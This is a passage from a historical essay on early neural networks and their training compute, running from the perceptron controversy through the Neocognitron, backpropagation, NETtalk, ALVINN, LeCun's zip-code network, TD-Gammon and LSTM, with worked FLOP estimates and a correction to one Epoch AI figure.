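The limit on corrections is an upper bound, and a real run might finish far sooner. The last column is for a different design, in which the first unit switches on when at least one point is dark, the second when at least two are, and so on, and the output weights alternate between +1 and −1. With two dark points the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, and with three it is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. This network needs only n² + n connections and no weight larger than 1, so the very rapid growth comes from using masks. But the perceptron rule trains only the output weights, so someone would have to know to use counting units and wire them in before training.

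Parity matters little for recognising objects. Minsky and Papert also showed that the order of connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece) grows without limit as the picture gets larger, which was a more serious problem for machine vision.

The theorems cover perceptrons whose first layer is fixed. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could compute parity. Yuxi Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, points out that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that such networks can compute any logical function, and that Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis contained many of them. But nobody had a general way to train the hidden layers. The theorems leave open whether one existed, how many examples it would need and how large the resulting network would be. On these points Minsky and Papert had only an opinion, that the extension to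 many layers would prove sterile. In a 1971 report for funding agencies they conceded that almost nothing was known about what such machines could compute, but they believed the machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

David Rumelhart and his colleagues, who made backpropagation widely known in 1986, wrote that this pessimism had been misplaced. Minsky and Papert replied in an expanded edition of their book in 1988 that little of significance had changed since 1969. Backpropagation reduces a network's error by gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Minsky and Papert expected this to fail on larger problems because it would converge slowly, need extremely large weights and get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. They also thought that no single uniform network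 could handle more than a few of the many small problems that make up intelligence. Their mathematics still holds, but this forecast was wrong, since AlexNet and the large language models are fairly uniform networks trained by gradient descent, and they improved as they grew.

### The decline of neural network research

Minsky later said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that the book put a stop to them. Others, whose recollections Yuxi Liu collected, remembered the decline starting earlier. Nils Nilsson recalled that when he interviewed for a job at SRI in 1961, a researcher warned him that neural network work was "premature" and could damage his reputation. Michael Arbib, who also worked on neural networks at the time, thought that before the book came out, funders and computer science departments had already turned to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge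 as explicit symbols and rules.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In a later article, he attributed the official view that the approach had to be abandoned to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own way of allocating resources. Olazaran assumed from the start that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so he was bound to find social causes. Still, Nilsson's and Arbib's recollections fit his account better than they fit Minsky's. Papert also distanced himself from the popular version, calling it a romantic story with the ring of a fairytale in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site.

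Funding also favoured symbolic AI. The Office of Naval Research supported Rosenblatt, but the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency backed symbolic AI on a larger scale. Kube-Dojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* attributes this comparison to Marvin Denicoff, the naval office's director of information sciences, as quoted by Olazaran.

The groups broke up over several years. Rosenblatt's last large machine, Tobermory, was a speech recogniser with 12,000 weights stored in magnetic cores. It filled a room, and by the time his group finished it in 1967, digital computers could simulate perceptrons faster. He died in 1971. Widrow successfully used a single adaptive neuron to cancel noise in signals. Hoff went to Intel, where he worked on the first microprocessors. The SRI group moved to AI based on logic.

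These researchers had also run out of ways to improve their networks. Widrow's group built a two-layer machine, MADALINE, with up to 1,000 weights, but could train only its first layer. Widrow recalled that they had badly wanted something like backpropagation. At SRI, Nilsson watched the group's leader, Charles Rosen, work by hand on squared paper through one scheme after another for changing the weights, but none worked.

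Minsky told Olazaran that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for gradient descent, but that the real problem was a lack of good ideas. The compute figures mostly support the second explanation. Epoch AI puts the best-known backpropagation experiment of 1986 at 670 million operations, slightly less than the 1960 perceptron, and a 7090 could have done that arithmetic in about two hours. Researchers could therefore have run small experiments with trained hidden layers throughout the period, but not large ones. Minsky said he had given up on big random networks partly because they might take thousands or millions of neurons, and he couldn't afford to build one.

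### The Neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, was one of the few who continued to build larger networks. His Cognitron of 1975 learned patterns without labels, but it treated the same pattern in a new position as a different one. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) solved this problem with a layered design based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual system, in which cells at each successive stage respond to larger and more complicated features.

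The Neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells detect features, and each one receives signals from a small patch of the layer before it. The S-cells in each layer form 24 sheets, called planes. All cells in a plane have the same weights, so the plane detects one feature wherever it occurs. C-cells make the response less dependent on position. Each C-cell is connected to a small area of one S-plane and responds strongly if any S-cell in that area does. Later designers called this step pooling. After three rounds of S-cells and C-cells, each C-plane has only one cell, which covers the whole picture.

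Leaving out a constant factor, the output of an S-cell is

(1 + e) / (1 + h) − 1, or 0 if this is negative

where e is the weighted sum of its inputs and h is an inhibiting signal that rises with the total activity in the patch. If a familiar corner gives e = 3 and h = 1, the output is 4/2 − 1 = 1. Extra strokes for which the cell has no weights might raise h to 3 without changing e, and the output then falls to 0.

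Learning is a competition. When a picture appears, the S-cells that cover roughly the same spot compete across all planes, and the one with the largest output becomes a candidate. Each plane keeps at most one winner, its strongest candidate. The winner's weights then grow by

change in weight = speed × closeness × input

where closeness is a fixed number that is larger for inputs near the centre of the patch. The inhibiting connection grows as well. Every other cell in the plane copies the change, so a feature seen once in one place becomes detectable everywhere. Since a plane that already responds strongly to a feature tends to win again when it reappears, other planes are left to learn other features. The method needs no labels and passes no errors backwards.

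In the main experiment, Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, at random positions on a 16 by 16 grid. Afterwards, each digit activated its own C-cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared and even with some distortion or noise.

| Layer | Cells | Inputs per cell | Connections | Separate trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6,144 | 25 | 153,600 | 600 |
| C1 | 2,400 | 25 | 60,000 | Fixed |
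| S2 | 1,536 | 600 | 921,600 | 14,400 |
| C2 | 864 | 25 | 21,600 | Fixed |
| S3 | 96 | 600 | 57,600 | 14,400 |
| C3 | 24 | 4 | 96 | Fixed |

That makes 1.21 million connections, about three and a half times as many as LeNet-5 had in 1998. The cells that supply the inhibiting signals add another 129,000. At two operations per connection, one picture takes about 2.7 million operations and 100 pictures take about 270 million, which matches the listed figure. The figure leaves out learning, which added little. Even if every plane had a winner, the computer would change only 29,400 weights per picture. This would take about 88,000 operations, or 3 per cent of the forward step, whereas backpropagation can add up to 200 per cent.

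Fukushima's network needed little compute to train, mainly because it learned from few pictures. He used five clean patterns and a rule that learned each feature after a few appearances. LeNet-5 was a smaller network but took about 10,000 times as much compute to train, because it used backpropagation and was shown 60,000 images about twenty times each, more than a million presentations in all. On a computer that ran a million instructions per second, the speed that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought AI programs were stuck at for decades, Fukushima's network would have taken between five minutes and a few hours to train.

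Memory was a tighter limit than speed. The network could still learn all ten digits, but only if Fukushima chose the settings and the order of presentation carefully. He suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer lacked the memory to test more. Doubling the planes would have quadrupled the trained weights to about 116,000. Showing that network each of the ten digits 20 times would have taken about 1.9 billion operations, more than any earlier system in Epoch AI's table.

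### Balancing a pole

In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson at the University of Massachusetts Amherst trained a much smaller system. It had to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right 50 times a second. Its only feedback was a signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, perhaps hundreds of pushes after the mistake that caused the failure.

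They divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 boxes and used two adaptive units, each with one weight per box. One unit chose the pushes. The other learned to predict failure, and it penalised the first unit as soon as a push moved the system into a box with a higher predicted risk, without waiting for the pole to fall.

With 324 weights and two operations per weight, each time step takes 648 operations. A run lasted at most 500,000 steps, or nearly three hours of simulated balancing. That many steps take 324 million operations, which matches the table. Much of that compute was probably spent after the system had learned to keep the pole up.

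## 1986 to 1990: backpropagation on minicomputers and workstations

Until the mid-1980s, most builders of neural networks either fixed the early layers by hand or trained them with rules that ignored errors at the output. Backpropagation could train every layer to reduce those errors. The compute used in the largest training runs had barely grown for a quarter of a century, but after the method became widely known in 1986, it grew about 300-fold in roughly three years.

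The table lists five runs from the period. Each count assumes 6 operations per connection for every example shown.

| System | Year | Connections | Examples × passes | Machine and running time | Count (FLOP) | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees | 1986 | 576 | 100 × 1,500 | – | 5.2 × 10^8 | 6.7 × 10^8 |
| NETtalk | 1987 | 18,320 | 5,120 × 50 | VAX-11/780, a few days | 2.8 × 10^10 | 2.8 × 10^10 |
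| ALVINN | 1988 | 36,627 | 1,200 × 40 | Probably a Warp, half an hour | 1.1 × 10^10 | None |
| Zip-code network | 1989 | 64,660 | 7,291 × 23 | Sun-4/260, 3 days | 6.5 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| Second digit network | 1989 | 98,442 | 9,840 × 30 | – | 1.7 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^11 |

The last two columns disagree badly only for the zip-code network, and there Epoch AI's figure is wrong.

### How backpropagation works

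Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described backpropagation in a short letter to *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They had already described it in a technical report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), and they credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently finding variants of it.

Take a network with inputs x, one layer of hidden units h and outputs o. The weights w lead from the inputs to the hidden units, and the weights v from the hidden units to the outputs. For an example whose correct output is d, the program works through six steps:

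| Step | Equation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden values | h = f(sum of w × x) | 2 for each w |
| 2. Outputs | o = f(sum of v × h) | 2 for each v |
| 3. Error signal at each output | p = (o − d) × o × (1 − o) | A few for each output |
| 4. Gradient of each v | p × h | 2 for each v |
| 5. Error signal at each hidden unit | q = (sum of v × p) × h × (1 − h) | 2 for each v |
| 6. Gradient of each w | q × x | 2 for each w |

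The function f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) squashes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is o × (1 − o), which explains that term in steps 3 and 5. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the squared error, ½ × (o − d)², rises as the weight rises. To reduce the error, the program moves each weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step × gradient

Suppose both inputs are 1. The first hidden unit has weights of 1 and −1 and the second has weights of 0.5 and −0.5, so both sums are 0 and both hidden values are 0.5. The output weights are 2 and −2, so the output is also 0.5. The correct output is 1, so the error signal at the output is (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125.

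Passing this back through the weight of 2 gives 2 × −0.125 × 0.25 = −0.0625 at the first hidden unit, and passing it back through the weight of −2 gives +0.0625 at the second. With a step of 1, the first hidden unit's weights rise by 0.0625 and the second's fall by the same amount. The second unit pushes the output down, so the update reduces its response. Both output weights also rise by 0.0625, and the output for this example moves from 0.5 to 0.547.

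The first layer needs no equivalent of step 5. If that layer has c₁ connections and the second has c₂, all six steps take 4c₁ + 6c₂ operations. This is between two and three times the 2c₁ + 2c₂ operations in the forward pass (steps 1 and 2).

Rumelhart and his colleagues added up the gradients over all the examples before changing any weight, so updating the weights took almost no computation. They also used momentum, adding a fraction of the previous weight change to each new one. With a fraction of 0.9, a constant gradient eventually produces steps ten times as large as they would be without momentum.

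### The family-tree network

The main experiment in the 1986 letter used two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 12 people each. The trees contained 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and the person or people who have that relationship to the first. Given "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to switch on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

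The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships. The person units fed into 6 hidden units and the relationship units into another 6. These 12 hidden units fed a layer of 12, then a layer of 6, and finally 24 output units, one for each person. This gives 144 + 72 + 144 + 72 + 144 = 576 connections, not counting the thresholds.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes, and it then got the other four right. With only four test cases, the hidden units were better evidence that the network had learned something general. One of the 6 units for people separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family, although the inputs marked none of these.

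The standard rule gives 6 × 576 × 100 × 1,500 = 518 million operations. Leaving out step 5 for the first layer reduces this to 454 million, and momentum and the other weight adjustments add about 1 per cent. Epoch AI lists 670 million. It also lists 390 million for a network from Carnegie Mellon University in August 1986, which is probably the version of the same task that Hinton described in *Learning distributed representations of concepts*.

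On any of these figures, the experiment that made backpropagation famous used no more compute than the total listed for the 1960 perceptron. The two networks also had similar numbers of trained weights, 576 in the 1986 network and 500 in the perceptron. The perceptron's listed total is based on machine time. The 1986 network used about four times as much compute as the perceptron's arithmetic probably required, which is still very little growth for 26 years.

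A second, even smaller network in the letter had six inputs, two hidden units and one output, and learned to detect whether a row of six dots was symmetrical about its middle. Training took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns, or about 8 million operations. Each hidden unit ended up with equal and opposite weights for dots that mirror each other, so the two halves of a symmetrical pattern cancelled. The sizes of the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-patterns a different sum, so only symmetrical patterns cancel.

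More than a thousand passes is a lot for such an easy problem, and slow convergence was one of Minsky and Papert's objections. Their other worry, local minima, looked less serious. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima, and that they had seen this only when a network had just enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections gave gradient descent a way around these minima. This was an early reason to make networks larger than necessary, but the evidence came from very small problems, and Minsky and Papert's objection was about large ones.

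### NETtalk

Terrence Sejnowski of Johns Hopkins University and Charles Rosenberg of Princeton trained a much larger network the following year. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987) describes the network, NETtalk, which turned written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. English spelling is a good test because it mixes rules and exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave", for example, but not in "have".

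NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and had to pronounce the middle one. Each position had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs representing features such as tongue position and stress. The program chose the phoneme whose features were closest to the output. The network had 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections, plus a threshold for each of the 309 units.

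The training text was 1,024 words of a first-grade child's informal speech. Early in training the network used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so a speech synthesiser connected to it produced babble. After 10 passes through the text the speech was understandable, and after 50 passes 95 per cent of the phonemes were correct. The network got 78 per cent of the phonemes right on the child's next 439 words, which it had not seen in training.

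Epoch AI's figure of 28 billion operations matches a count with five letters per word, which gives 1,024 × 5 × 50 = 256,000 letters at 6 × 18,320 operations each. The running time is consistent with this. On a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer common in university laboratories, a network of 10,000 weights processed about 2 letters per second during training. NETtalk, a larger network, would have processed slightly more than one per second, so 256,000 letters would have taken 2.8 days. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that training took "a few days". This supports the number of letters, but not the number of operations per letter.

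The estimate of computation per letter is probably too high. Nearly nine-tenths of the connections are in the first layer, where step 5 is unnecessary, and omitting it there lowers the total to about 20 billion. The program also skipped the backward step for any output that was already within 0.1 of its target. Only 7 of the 203 inputs were on at any moment, so most of the first layer's arithmetic was multiplication by zero. A program that skipped the zeros could have done the forward and backward steps with about an eighth of the listed total, but this simulator probably didn't skip them, because it was built for networks of any layout.

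By the standard rule, training a network with 10,000 weights on 2 letters per second takes 120,000 FLOP/s. At that speed, the family-tree network would have taken 72 minutes to train. Rumelhart and colleagues did not report which computer they used or how long the training took, but an ordinary laboratory could clearly have run an experiment of that size.

NETtalk was closer to the limit of what its computers could handle. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used a window of seven letters partly because nearby letters matter most to pronunciation, and partly because their computers restricted them to small networks. They knew that the pronunciation of some words depends on letters further away. In later, unpublished experiments, Sejnowski used a window of 11 letters and trained on 18,000 dictionary words, and the network got 92 per cent of the phonemes right in 2,000 words it had not seen. If it still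 had 80 hidden units and the words averaged seven letters, one pass through the training words would have taken about 21 billion operations, three-quarters of the total for the original training run.

Epoch AI lists the same 28 billion operations for a separate dictionary version of NETtalk, which is probably too low. After training on 1,000 common words, the network went through a dictionary of about 20,000 words five times and reached 90 per cent accuracy. With seven letters per word, those five passes alone come to 77 billion operations for a network of NETtalk's size.

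### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a van. It had 1,217 inputs: a 30 by 32 camera image, an 8 by 32 image from a laser range finder, and one unit that indicated whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the last supplied the road-brightness signal for the next image.

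Pomerleau's network had 1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46 = 36,627 connections, about twice as many as NETtalk. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads because collecting real ones in enough variety was impractical. After 40 passes, its output was within two units of the correct direction for about 90 per cent of new simulated pictures. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, about as well as the best conventional systems did.

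Epoch AI has no entry for ALVINN. The standard rule gives 6 × 36,627 × 1,200 × 40 = 10.5 billion operations. A more exact count is about 7 billion, because 96 per cent of the connections are in the first layer. ALVINN was larger than NETtalk but took less compute to train, because it processed only 48,000 pictures in all, compared with NETtalk's 256,000 letters.

Pomerleau put the training time at half an hour. By the standard rule, that requires almost 6 million FLOP/s, about 50 times the speed of NETtalk's VAX, so he presumably used the Warp, a parallel computer developed at Carnegie Mellon. Such fast training made it practical to train on live camera images. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a smaller version could learn to steer this way in under five minutes by copying a human driver.

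### The zip-code network

Yann LeCun had moved to Bell Laboratories, where his group worked on reading handwritten digits. The group's previous system used convolutional filters that the researchers had designed by hand. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained the filters too.

The input was a 16 by 16 pixel greyscale image. Like Fukushima's Neocognitron, the network had sheets of units with shared weights, here called feature maps. The first hidden layer had 12 maps of 8 by 8 units, with each unit connected to a 5 by 5 patch of the image. The patches for neighbouring units were two pixels apart, so each map had a quarter as many units as the image had pixels. The second layer had 12 maps of 4 by 4 units, and each unit combined 5 by 5 patches from 8 of the 12 maps in the first. The last two layers, with 30 hidden units and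 10 output units, were fully connected.

| Layer | Units | Connections per unit | Connections | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 768 | 26 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden layer | 192 | 201 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden layer | 30 | 193 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 31 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Each unit's connections include one for its own threshold, which it did not share with other units.

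LeCun and colleagues trained the network on 7,291 digits from American mail. They changed the weights after every digit instead of once per pass, and found that this converged much faster, especially on large sets with many similar examples. The weights received 7,291 small corrections in each pass, where the 1986 method would have made one. The network needed 23 passes. If it had needed 1,500, as the family trees network did, training would have taken more than six months.

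After training, the network misread 10 of the training digits and 102 of the 2,007 test digits, or 5.0 per cent. Where a wrong answer was worse than no answer, it could reject the most doubtful 12.1 per cent of digits and misread 1 per cent of the rest. LeCun and colleagues noted that backpropagation had scaled up far better than small artificial problems had suggested. This was evidence against Minsky and Papert's forecast of the year before, though the network was still small.

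### Twenty-three passes, counted twice

The standard rule gives:

6 × 64,660 connections × 7,291 digits × 23 passes = 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10^12, which is 23 times as much. The paper gives the length of training both as 23 passes and as 167,693 presentations, which is 23 times the 7,291 training examples. Whoever made the estimate apparently took the number of presentations for the number of training examples and counted the 23 passes again, which gives exactly the listed figure.

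The running time also supports the lower total. The network trained for three days, or 259,200 seconds, on a Sun-4/260, a workstation that did about a million FLOP/s on standard tests of linear algebra. The lower total requires 250,000 FLOP/s, a quarter of that speed, which is plausible given the 17 per cent utilization that OpenAI assumed for CPUs. The listed total requires 5.8 million FLOP/s, several times what the machine could do.

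It would even have had to run faster than a chip made for the purpose. LeCun's group ran the finished network on a signal processor with a peak speed of 25 million FLOP/s to read digits quickly. The chip classified a little over 30 prepared digits per second, using only about 4 million FLOP/s.

The group used a variant of Newton's method, which requires some extra arithmetic because it estimates the error's curvature as well as its slope. Even a complete extra backward step for every digit would raise the total only to 1.1 × 10^11, about one-fourteenth of the listed figure.

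A second network from the same group also fits the lower count. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a network with 98,442 connections, trained for 30 passes on the 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones. The rule gives 1.7 × 10^11, and Epoch AI lists 1.8 × 10^11. The table implies that this network took only an eighth as much compute as the zip-code network, which can't be right, because it had more connections, more examples and more passes.

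The correct figure for the zip-code network is therefore about 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP. The counts Karpathy (2022) used when he rebuilt the network give the same total. LeNet-5 thus took 43 times as much compute in 1998 as its predecessor had nine years earlier, rather than only twice as much, based on the listed figure.

The correction also makes the source of the growth since 1986 clearer. The zip-code network took 125 times as much compute as the family trees. The family trees would have needed 72 minutes on NETtalk's VAX, while the zip-code network ran for 72 hours, 60 times as long, on a Sun that was only about twice as fast as the VAX. If the 1986 machine was about as fast as a VAX, most of the growth came from researchers' willingness to wait longer, because they now had a problem that justified several days of computing.

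Training runs could not get much longer. LeCun and colleagues described their training time as "only" three days because Alexander Waibel, a speech recognition researcher, had needed 18 days to train a network with about 18,000 connections on an Alliant mini-supercomputer. Waibel found this prohibitive and proposed building large networks from smaller ones trained separately. LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories also tried several fully connected networks and some with fewer feature maps, which did worse. The figure of 6.5 × 10^10 operations excludes these trials.

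### What weight sharing saved

Weight sharing reduced the network's 64,660 connections to 9,760 separate weights. The first hidden layer had 12 maps of 64 units, and the units in each map used the same 25 weights, so the filters needed 12 × 25 = 300 weights instead of 19,200. The layer also had 768 individual thresholds, for a total of 1,068 parameters.

Weight sharing saved much less arithmetic, because the forward and backward steps still have to process every connection and only the final change to the weights takes fewer operations. Each digit took about 368,000 operations, counting two per weight change and leaving out step 5 for the first layer. If every connection had its own weight, each digit would have taken 477,000, so sharing saved 23 per cent. If the group had changed the weights only once per pass, the saving would have been close to zero.

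Local connections accounted for the larger reduction in arithmetic. If every unit in the first two hidden layers had connected to the whole layer below, the network would have had about 351,000 connections, more than five times as many, and by the same calculation training would have taken more than two weeks instead of three days.

The group shared weights mainly because it had a limited number of examples. A network with fewer free weights has less capacity to memorise its training set, so it needs fewer examples to do well on new ones. Sharing also saved memory. At four bytes per weight, 9,760 weights take 39,040 bytes, whereas 64,660 would take 258,640 bytes and nearly fill the 262,144-byte memory of the signal processor's board.

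One of the fully connected networks had a single layer of 40 hidden units and 10,690 connections, each with its own weight. It had about as many weights to fit as the zip-code network but needed only a sixth of the arithmetic per digit. It misread 8.1 per cent of the test digits, against 5.0 per cent for the zip-code network, and had to reject 19.4 per cent to bring its error down to 1 per cent. Weight sharing and local connections let the Bell Laboratories group make use of more computation without collecting more digits.

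## 1991 to 2000: TD-Gammon, LSTM, LeNet-5 and the first neural language model

In 1989, three days on a workstation was a long training run. During the 1990s a few researchers trained networks for a month, and soon after the decade ended one group spread a single run over 40 processors. But most networks stayed small. Epoch AI lists training compute for eighteen systems published between late 1991 and mid-1999, and only four used more than 10^13 FLOP. The smallest, a 1992 network that predicted how cancer drugs work, took 53 million operations, less than a tenth as many as the 1960 perceptron.

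### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is a race in which two players each move fifteen checkers around a board of 24 points, according to the roll of two dice. There are 21 different rolls and on average about 20 legal moves for each, or several hundred continuations per turn, so a program can't look far ahead and has to judge positions well instead. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained an earlier backgammon network, Neurogammon, on the recorded games of human experts, and it won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He used no human games for its successor. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes how he trained networks that played both sides of every game and learned only from who won.

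A game between decent players lasts 50 to 60 moves, and the result alone doesn't show which of them were good. Temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton published in 1988, gives the network a target at every move, namely its own estimate one move later. Two equations describe it:

weight change = step × (next estimate − present estimate) × trace

trace = present gradient + λ × previous trace

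The estimate is the network's output, here the probability that White wins. The gradient is the rate at which that output rises as the weight rises, and backpropagation supplies it. The trace adds up the gradients from all positions so far in the game, and older positions count for less:

trace = g(t) + λ × g(t − 1) + λ² × g(t − 2) + …

The number λ ranges from 0, where the rule corrects only the latest estimate, to 1, where it corrects all the earlier estimates just as strongly. Setting it to 1 amounts to training every position on the final result. Tesauro used 0.7, with a step size of 0.1. After the last move, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces the next estimate.

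Suppose White's estimated chance rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in one move. A weight with a gradient of 0.2 in the present position and 0.1 in the one before has a trace of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27, if all earlier gradients were zero. The weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.27 = 0.0027. This slightly raises the estimates for both positions and for others that resemble them.

Samuel's checkers program had also learned from the difference between successive scores. But it could only add up features that Samuel had chosen, and he had to give it a fixed intermediate goal, winning pieces. Tesauro's first networks received only the board position, encoded as 198 numbers, and could form their own features in a hidden layer.

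Tesauro expected little from the self-play networks. With random weights, a network won about 1 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, and its games against itself could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games of self-play, the best network, with 40 hidden units, won 66.2 per cent of its games against Gammontool. The best network he trained on more than 15,000 expert positions, with the same inputs, won 59.4 per cent.

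Larger networks played better but needed more training games. A network with 10 hidden units took about 50,000 games, one with 20 took 100,000 and one with 40 took 200,000. The time per game also rose with the number of weights, so the total training time rose with the square of that number. On an IBM RS/6000 workstation, training took several hours for the smallest network and two weeks for the largest.

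For version 1.0 of TD-Gammon, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input and doubled the hidden layer to 80 units. This network had over 25,000 weights and played over 300,000 training games, which took more than a month on the RS/6000. It won 73 per cent of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60 per cent against Neurogammon.

### Counting the moves TD-Gammon rejected

At 55 moves per game, 300,000 games contain 16.5 million positions. If the count includes only the learning from each position, the standard rule gives:

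6 × 25,000 connections × 16.5 million positions = 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP

But the network also chose the moves. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explained that it scored every legal move at each turn and played the best one. With 20 legal moves, that means 20 forward steps at 2 operations per connection, then one backward step at 4:

(20 × 2 + 4) × 25,000 connections × 16.5 million positions = 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP

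Epoch AI's figure of 1.8 × 10^13 fits the count that includes the rejected moves. Those moves belong in the total because self-play was part of the training run and produced all of its examples. Choosing a move took ten times as much arithmetic as the backward step that followed it.

The running time also supports the higher count. Performing 1.8 × 10^13 operations in 30 days requires an average of about 7 million FLOP/s. Tesauro did not say which RS/6000 he used, but the slowest model of 1990 had a peak speed of 40 million FLOP/s. At the 17 per cent utilisation that OpenAI assumed for CPUs, it would have run at 6.8 million FLOP/s. The learning alone would have needed only about 1 million FLOP/s.

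The match is closer than the method's accuracy justifies. TD-Gammon had four outputs, for a normal or a double-value win by either side, and the update formula requires a separate trace for each output. Keeping four traces for every weight would raise the total to about 2.5 × 10^13. The long games at the start add less, since even an average of 1,000 moves over the first thousand games would increase the number of positions by only 6 per cent.

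The entry probably refers to the smaller run, because it is dated May 1992, when Tesauro's journal article on the method appeared. A later version trained on 1.5 million games. Its learning alone would take 1.2 × 10^13 operations, which is also near the listed figure.

### TD-Gammon's playing strength

The table gives both counts for each version. The counts assume that the number of moves per game was the same and that the program did not search further ahead during training.

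| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Learning only (FLOP) | With all candidate moves (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-only network | 40 | 200,000 | 5.3 × 10^11 | 3.9 × 10^12 | Level with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^13 | Lost 13 points in 51 games against experts |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | 3.3 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^13 | Lost 7 points in 38 games against experts |
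| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 9.1 × 10^13 | Lost 1 point in 40 games against an expert |

*TD-Gammon*, an MIT lecture note, also gives 1.5 million games for the program that came close to the best human players. On the higher count, that run took more compute than any other 1990s system in the database, which has no separate entry for it.

Bill Robertie, a former world champion, was one of the opponents in the first match and the only opponent in the last. He estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players, while most commercial programs lost well over one point. He put the gap for version 2.1 at a few hundredths of a point. Dice make backgammon results noisy, and 40 games are too few to measure a gap that small.

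Some of the improvement also came from search during play. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 looked one move further ahead than 1.0, which added no training compute. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro claims that even without this search the program's judgement of positions rivalled that of human experts.

Changes in how people play are better evidence of TD-Gammon's strength than its match scores. For 30 years, experts had opened rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon had played out the alternatives thousands of times, and slotting did worse than moving one of the rearmost checkers. Top players tried the other move, won tournaments with it and almost entirely abandoned slotting.

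Tesauro had suggested in 1991 that training much larger networks on a supercomputer or special hardware might bring further substantial gains. His results supported this, since every increase in hidden units and games had helped. Self-play also gave him plenty of examples, so the limit at IBM was computing time. Under his square law, a network with ten times as many weights would have taken a hundred times as long to train, or about eight years on the same workstation.

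### LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden values back in as inputs at the next step. Backpropagation trains it by working backwards through the steps as if each were a layer. At every step it multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function, which is at most 0.25. With a weight of 1, the signal shrinks at least fourfold per step, and after 100 steps less than 10^−60 of it is left. The network therefore has almost no chance of learning how its output depends on an input from 100 steps earlier.

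Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, replaced the ordinary hidden units with memory cells. Leaving out some scaling, a cell works like this:

new content = old content + input gate × new information

output = output gate × squashed content

The gates are units with trained weights and values between 0 and 1. One controls when the cell takes in new input, and the other controls when it outputs its stored content. That content carries over from each step to the next with a fixed weight of 1, so an error signal can travel back through any number of steps without shrinking.

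Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the design on artificial sequences. In one task, each step supplied a random number and a marker, and at the end the network had to give the sum of the two marked numbers. The longest sequences had about 1,050 steps. A network with only 93 weights learned the task, but it needed 853,000 sequences:

6 × 93 weights × 1,050 steps × 853,000 sequences = 5.0 × 10^11 FLOP

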